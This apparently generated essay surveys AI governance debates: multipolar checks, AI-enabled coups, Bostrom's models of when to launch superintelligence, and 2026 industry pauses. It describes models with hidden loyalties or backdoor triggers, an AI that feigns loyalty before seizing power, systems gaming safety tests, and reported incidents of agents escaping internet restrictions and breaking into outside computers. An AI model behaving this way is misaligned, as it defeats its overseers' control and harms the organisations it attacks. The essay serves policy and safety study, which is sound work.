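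The philosopher Karl Popper thought political theory advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler. Peterson and colleagues think the plans of Bostrom and Yudkowsky return to the older question, except that engineers would build the perfect dictator rather than find one. Their own model is the American constitution. Its framers cared more about avoiding tyranny than achieving the best government, so they divided power among bodies that obstruct one another. Such a system is slow, but Peterson and colleagues think avoiding the worst outcomes is worth the delay.

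They agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff is more likely than a slow one. But they argue that if engineers know how to give the first AGI a goal and keep it there, they also know how to stop it from taking over, and should use that ability to let many parties deploy such systems at the same time so that none dominates. This is a good reply to anyone who plans a benevolent takeover, but it helps less if the engineers cannot control the first machine at all.

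Many AIs can keep one another in check only if none of them can break into the others, so the plan depends on secure software. Peterson's group point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a formal proof of its security. If the proof is right, that security holds however intelligent the attacker is. But the proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and the group concede that companies rarely adopt protection that costs even 3 per cent more than an insecure system.

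A second difficulty with voluntary exchange is that people who own nothing will have nothing to trade if machines outdo everyone at every kind of work. The authors recommend Drexler's "Inheritance Day", on which everyone then alive would receive an equal, tradable share of all the unclaimed resources in space. A trust would hold most of each share and release it gradually, since nobody has experience of managing such wealth. The plan takes nothing from present owners, so they have less reason to oppose it than ordinary redistribution. But a title to part of an asteroid is worth little if a company with superintelligence mines it first and nobody can enforce the title.

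To guard against dangers from nanotechnology, Peterson's group propose a network of defensive systems that watch one another and act against any member that misbehaves. They write that the network would keep "an effective monopoly of force" and enforce rules of voluntary conduct. If it worked worldwide and could protect itself, it would nearly meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, as an enforced code. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether one party may control the enforcement and set its goals. Peterson's group also see no simple way to install the network. A country that could deploy it before the others might strike first, even if nobody wanted a war.

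### A company one year ahead

Suppose a company builds an AI that can do all its research, and its closest rival needs another year to do the same. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. At that pace, nine times the normal speed, the company would make nine years of progress before its rival began to speed up.

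*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows with a toy model why the effect of a lead depends on the type of growth. Let two groups grow along the same curve,

E(t) = exp(tⁿ),

with one group *c* years ahead. The leader is then larger by a factor of exp((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ). In ordinary exponential growth, *n* is 1, and a one-year lead keeps the leader about 2.7 times as large for ever. If *n* is 2, growth itself accelerates, and the same lead makes the leader 20 times as large when *t* is 1 and about 150 times as large when *t* is 2. The model leaves out copying. In practice, Davidson and colleagues note, training costs fall so fast that others can often reproduce a leading system one or two years later. The leader will have moved on by then. It could also stretch its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

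Under Bostrom's principles, the company should use some of its lead to work on safety, and bring its rivals and several governments into a joint project that serves everyone. But nothing forces it to do this, because it no longer needs the others, and its promises become harder to enforce every month. A contract signed two years earlier would help, but only if the state enforcing it is still stronger than the company.

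Peterson's group would want many parties to deploy the technology at once. If the company publishes everything immediately, it gives up its dominance, but it also loses the year it could have spent on safety and gives dangerous abilities to anyone with enough computers. If it releases the technology gradually, it decides who gets what and remains in charge. A thousand customers running copies of one model would not be independent powers, because every copy has the same flaws and perhaps the same hidden instructions. Checks and balances require several developers of similar strength, which this world lacks.

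The company could instead keep the model on its own computers and give competitors, auditors, legislators and other governments access to the same version that its executives use. Outsiders would get comparable advice and could strengthen their own defences, while the company could still block requests for help with, say, a biological weapon. Davidson and colleagues recommend this kind of access. It does less than the other two plans to settle who should rule, but it is the easiest of the three to start before anyone is a year ahead. However, outsiders would need a way to check that the executives have no better model.

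### Problems that obedience does not solve

Bostrom initially worried about both the machines and their owners, but many later writers saw controlling the machine as the main problem. They thought that failing to control it would mean losing everything, and that a controlled machine would solve the remaining problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against this view.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. In a real intelligence explosion, leaders would face new problems at a similar pace, and some of their decisions could shift power without any fighting. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so a company that reached the resources of the solar system first could outgrow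 every country without attacking any of them.

Leaving these problems to an obedient superintelligence has two drawbacks. First, some of the problems will arise before superintelligence exists. A person who seizes a country with the help of a moderately advanced AI will also own the better one that follows, and nobody else will be able to ask it to restore the balance. Second, some solutions take years to prepare or depend on people not yet knowing who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to decide now how an AI should act when its instructions conflict. For instance, an AI might be required to follow both the US constitution and the president, and the president might order something that may be unconstitutional.

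### AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues consider an owner who wants power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI could remove that need. They cite a forecast that the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for one human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level AI workers, all of whom might obey one person.

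They describe three mechanisms, which can reinforce one another.

| Mechanism | How it could lead to a coup | Safeguards they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | A president replaces soldiers and officials with machines that follow his orders even when these are illegal | Train AI to follow the law; let no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup |
| Secret loyalty | A chief executive has hidden loyalties built into systems that the army later buys | Audit models, training data and code; buy military AI from several independent developers |
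| Exclusive access | A few insiders have much better hacking, planning and weapons design than anyone else | Share abilities with several institutions; disclose what models can do and how computers are used |

A secret loyalty could spread in stages. An executive first replaces human engineers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on to its successors. Years later, robots with this loyalty pass the army's tests. There need not be many of them, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene.

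Nobody has staged such a coup, and it would take AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. There is some evidence for secret loyalties, but it is limited. Researchers have trained language models to hide a goal until a trigger appears. In a 2025 experiment, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Auditors therefore need this deeper access, which companies may refuse for security reasons, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence.

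A leader who wants power could also try to remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues answer that he could not cancel every contract or dismantle every oversight body alone, and that many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy chance arose. They also warn that an AI that only pretends to be loyal may carry out the coup and then take power for itself.

They advise governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. This conflicts with plans to put advanced AI in one national or international project. A single project would end the race, but no outsider would have the skill to audit it, and every army would depend on the same supplier. A government that fears a race more than a coup could accept the advice and still choose a single project.

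### What the companies have promised

No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, introduced in 2019, which capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and gave everything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled the company. Its 2018 charter also commits it to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead, though OpenAI judges whether a rival qualifies.

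OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, with a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In a simplified example, investors put in 10 billion dollars, their returns are capped at 100 times that amount, and the company eventually returns five trillion. Under the old rule, they would keep one trillion and the non-profit would get four. A 26 per cent stake would give it 1.3 trillion, before any extra shares. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors, but nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start.

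Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can choose a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The arrangement affects who directs the company but does not require it to share its profits. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. These are personal pledges, and the co-founders choose who receives the money.

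The same month, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should behave. Under it, Claude should refuse to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This is one of the rules Davidson and colleagues had asked for. But Anthropic can rewrite the document, and it covers only the general-purpose Claude models, not those the company trains for specialised uses. The coup researchers warn about a few insiders having exclusive access to a model without such a rule.

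## When should it happen? Bostrom on delay and the calls to slow down

Treaties and safeguards against coups take years to prepare, so most people who propose them would like superintelligence to arrive later. But the longer it takes to arrive, the more people will die of diseases it might cure. Bostrom weighed these two concerns in works from 2003, 2014 and 2026, and his answer depended largely on whose lives he counted. A few months after the last of these works appeared, leading AI companies began to ask for ways to slow down.

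### The price of a second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with what delay costs. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations per second out of each star, and that simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

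human lives at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Some readers would doubt that a computer can contain a person, so Bostrom repeated the sum with ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss still came to more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety first, even though this argument seems to favour going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future lasts one billion, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, which is as bad as raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Nobody could delay technology for that long, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any delay people could really cause.

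The argument counts people who may never exist. A "person-affecting" view instead holds that people's obligations are mainly to those who are alive now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, a terrible loss but one that Bostrom compared to poverty and disease. People now alive might also gain enormously from advanced technology, but only if it came before they died. Somebody who holds this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and Bostrom did not calculate that balance in 2003.

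### Faster computers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether people should welcome faster progress in computer hardware. Faster progress would bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time for research on controlling it. It could also make takeoff more abrupt, because the first program that worked could immediately run on a huge stock of powerful machines. And cheap computing power can make up for a lack of understanding, so somebody might build superintelligence by crude trial and error, with a design that nobody could predict.

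Bostrom tentatively concluded that faster progress in hardware was undesirable if future people count morally, though he doubted that anyone could do much to slow it. Governments now have more influence over that progress than he expected, because so few companies make advanced chips.

The book also separates two kinds of danger. The total risk of nuclear war grows with every year that states keep nuclear weapons. The arrival of superintelligence is a danger that humanity passes through once, and hurrying does not reduce it, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. Bostrom thought the transition would be safer later, after researchers had worked longer on control. In 2002 he had wanted superintelligence early, as protection against nanotechnology, and he still allowed that a large enough danger from elsewhere could justify haste.

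### A simple calculation

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of danger pull against each other. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people now alive die each year, and that a successful superintelligence would put an end to these deaths. A launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Safety research lowers that risk by a constant proportion, at a rate *r*, so after *t* years it is 0.2e^(−rt). To survive, a person has to live until the launch, and the launch has to go well. The probability of both is

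S(t) = e^(−0.01t) × (1 − 0.2e^(−rt)).

The first factor shrinks as people die waiting, while the second grows as the launch becomes safer. Setting the derivative of S to zero gives the best delay:

t = (1/r) × ln(0.2 × (0.01 + r) / 0.01).

If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero.

| Rate at which the risk falls (*r*) | Best delay | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
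| 0.2 a year | 7.2 years | 4.8% | 88.6% |
| 0.05 a year | 3.6 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
| 0.01 a year | None | 20% | 80% |

Launching today gives everyone an 80 per cent chance of survival. At the middle rate, the best possible delay raises that by only a third of a percentage point. At the fastest rate, waiting matters much more, and waiting too long does less harm than not waiting at all. Even a 20-year delay, almost three times as long as the best one, gives an 81.6 per cent chance of survival.

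The formula leaves out how well people live, whether rivals also wait, whether the pause itself slows safety research, and everyone born later. For someone who cares mainly about future generations, the downside of waiting is the chance that some other disaster ends humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, 0.001 replaces 0.01 in the formula, and the best delays become 18, 46 and 79 years. The 79-year delay applies when safety research is slow, the case in which waiting was pointless for the people now alive.

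Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had earlier made a similar comparison between background dangers and the danger of launching AGI. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks, and worried that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer.

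### Bostrom's model for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes up the question he left open in 2003. He rejects the comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, a launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

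(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Delay brings in the rate of safety progress. If *p₀* is the risk today, *m₀* the present death rate (1/40) and *m₁* the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)).

This is the formula from the simple calculation, but it assumes that some people still die after the launch. Bostrom tried starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent, and rates of safety progress that remove from 0 to 99 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The table shows some of his results.

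| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom finds long delays worthwhile only when the starting risk is very high and research reduces it neither too fast nor too slowly. If research is fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is no need to wait long, but if it is very slow, many people would die before waiting made much difference.

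He then varies the assumptions about what people value. They may care less about distant years, discounting them by 1.5, 3 or 5 per cent a year. Life after the launch may be two or ten times as good as life today, and each additional year may be worth less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom says these changes do not overturn the basic result, but they matter a great deal in some cases. Suppose the technical forecast is fixed, with a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year. Under the basic model, it is best to launch immediately. If future years are discounted at 3 per cent, it is best to wait 29 years. If life afterwards is also twice as good, an immediate launch is again best, and if extra years are worth less and less, the best wait is 4.4 years.

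Even the best delay can leave a very high risk. With all three changes at their middle values, and a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 8.4 years, which still leaves a 20.6 per cent chance that everyone dies. Bostrom's heart patient might accept those odds, but he would be consenting only for himself, while the decision about AI would put eight billion other people at risk without their consent.

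People's interests also differ. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because the old and the sick may not live to benefit from a later launch and the poor have less to lose from an early one. Young, healthy and comfortable people have more reason to wait. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents and grandchildren worry about each other.

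### Hurrying, then pausing

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, so Bostrom divided the future into phases. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have it, they can test the AGI itself and use it to help with their work. He assumes that they reduce the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, then by 25 per cent over the next year. The risk falls by almost half over these 16 months. Progress then slows to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and to 2 per cent a year after that.

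In most of these scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years after AGI exists but before its makers deploy it widely. If people can also speed up the work that comes before AGI, they often should. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With AGI 20 years away and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best plan would skip all 20 years and then pause for 1.3 years.

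Bostrom's recommendation follows closely from the phases he assumed. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in his results because he assumed progress would slow at those points. The model cannot show whether the early burst of progress will happen. The burst also depends on the machine staying under control while people study it, and on no rival being only weeks behind. Yudkowsky's worry about systems that behave well only while they are weak counts against skipping the earlier years.

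Bostrom also added safety tests to the model. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, and the developer decides after each result whether to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario with AGI five years away, tests lengthened the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, they shortened the pause by two years. The model treats the tests as weak but assumes that systems don't game them. A machine that recognised a test could pass it while remaining dangerous.

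Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong in practice. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A temporary halt may also become permanent.

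Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use its lead to work on safety. This requires no new authority, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk of bureaucracy or military control. An international ban could cover everyone, but he fears that it would never end or would require worldwide surveillance.

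The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom himself claims less, writing that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. According to a note at the top of the forum version, he had planned to include future generations but set that work aside. In the discussion below the paper, he apparently added that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. The paper therefore does not retract his 2003 argument.

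Bostrom's argument has another gap, which matters even to people who care only about the living. He concedes that good anti-ageing treatments, developed without superintelligence, could make it sensible to wait as long as 50 years. He does not estimate how likely such treatments are, although a society that expected to wait would have a strong reason to fund them.

### From one company's essay to a joint warning

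In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) interpreted Bostrom's paper to mean that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky. By September, Clark had put his name to a proposal for slowing down.

In June, Anthropic called for an option to slow down in *When AI builds itself*, and a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", supported the idea. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, and Musk,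 whose company xAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is right".

The first step is the only one a company can take alone. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The "Racing to the Precipice" model predicts similar behaviour, because a team in the model can take only the precautions its lead allows.

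On 28 September, more than 20 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The lead authors were Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge University. Their co-authors included Hinton, Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. Another author was Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 AAAI panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

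Chan and his co-authors point out that only a few thousand people now do the most advanced AI research, while copies of an expert-level system could add the equivalent of millions. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects lasting months. The group does not treat the explosion as certain. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they think limited hardware, work that is hard to automate, and diminishing returns to research could stop or prevent it. They want governments to prepare anyway, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

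### A speed limit for AI

The summary GovAI published begins with proposals for gathering information. Auditors would work inside the leading companies, and the companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems improve, how they divide their research spending, and whether they let AI make important research decisions. Governments now learn these things mostly when companies choose to publish them.

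The next group of measures would let governments control the pace:

- a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities;
- safety requirements that a company must meet before it continues;
- monitoring of high-stakes experiments, with the means to shut them down;
- research on isolated networks, so that a system cannot easily escape;
- international agreements to slow down together, with methods of verification that engineers develop in advance.

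Governments would also prepare in case they failed to prevent an intelligence explosion. They would require AI systems to follow the law, help citizens and courts to challenge unlawful uses of AI, and write emergency plans for cyberattacks, engineered diseases, mass unemployment and loss of control.

Limiting the speed of AI progress requires a way to measure it. If regulators allowed a company's best model to gain 15 points a year on some index of ability, a company that had doubled its pace by using AI would reach the limit in six months and then have to stop for six. The rule would have to cover unreleased models, because those do the research. Companies might also improve skills that the index does not measure, or train models to score badly on purpose. METR's estimates for Anthropic show how uncertain the measurements could be, because the company would have broken a limit of twice its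 old speed under some analyses of the benchmarks but not under others.

A shutdown option must also exist before anyone needs it. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a company would make ten weeks of progress at the old pace while officials took a week to decide. Somebody would need the legal power to stop an experiment the same day a problem appears, and clear rules for when to use it. False alarms would be expensive, and after several, officials might hesitate in a real emergency.

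Bostrom would hurry towards AGI, while Chan and his co-authors want to be able to slow development just before it. But Bostrom's short pause requires many of the same capabilities, because somebody has to recognise when to start it and then make every company stop at once.

### What the companies paused

Several pauses in 2026 followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan reports that about 1,200 of the agents had reached the internet without permission. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The dates and durations in the table come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet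 curbs* (2026).

| Company | What it paused | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and the riskier training environments | The three break-ins | Several weeks |
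| OpenAI | All other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | On 20 September, an agent in training got past internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot | No fixed end; until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |

The Associated Press gave a different reason for the last pause, linking it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it.

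These pauses show that a company will stop valuable work when it sees a specific fault, but they were too short to achieve much else. In the simple calculation, two weeks of safety research at the fastest rate would lower a 20 per cent risk to 19.8 per cent. Even at the rate that Bostrom hopes for once AGI exists, it would fall only to about 19.1 per cent. The companies were repairing the barriers around their agents, and such repairs can be worth far more than two weeks of general research if the barriers hold. But OpenAI had to stop again within a month of restarting its largest run.

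### The White House accord and the case against slowing down

President Trump refused to slow the industry down. In September he dismissed calls for guardrails, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He later said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed an accord on superintelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

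The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Auditors could supply some of the information that Chan and his co-authors want, but none of the three commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI.

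The argument against the United States pausing alone is serious. If it did, MIRI expects the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months. A longer pause would then give up the American lead without preventing superintelligence. This is a reason to negotiate with China before slowing down, and to build the means of verification now. It is a weaker reason to reject any pause, since a developer with a six-month lead could use three months for safety work and still be ahead.

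Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's voluntary decision to hold back a model. Companies can handle many faults this way, because a dangerous product also hurts the firm that sells it. Voluntary delay works less well when it would let a rival win, which is why people ask for an agreement.

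Pacing may also make no difference to the outcome. In the simple calculation, people now alive gain nothing from waiting if safety research lowers the risk by only 1 per cent a year. Whether pacing helps therefore depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

Critics also argue that slowing down favours the companies already ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders called for pacing, make some of the most capable models, and they can pay for auditors and secure data centres more easily than a new firm can. Musk's support for pacing is some evidence against a purely selfish motive, since his company has been trying to catch up with them.

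Whether the charge is fair depends partly on the rule. Suppose the leader scores 150 on an index, a rival scores 140, and both can gain ten points a year. If a speed limit holds each of them to five, the rival needs two years instead of one to reach the leader's present score, and it never closes the gap. Under a ceiling of 160, like the common one in *AI 2040*, the leader must stop after a year and the rival catches up a year later. The ceiling is fairer to the rival but more dangerous if the agreement collapses, because the companies would start racing again with nobody far enough ahead to take precautions.
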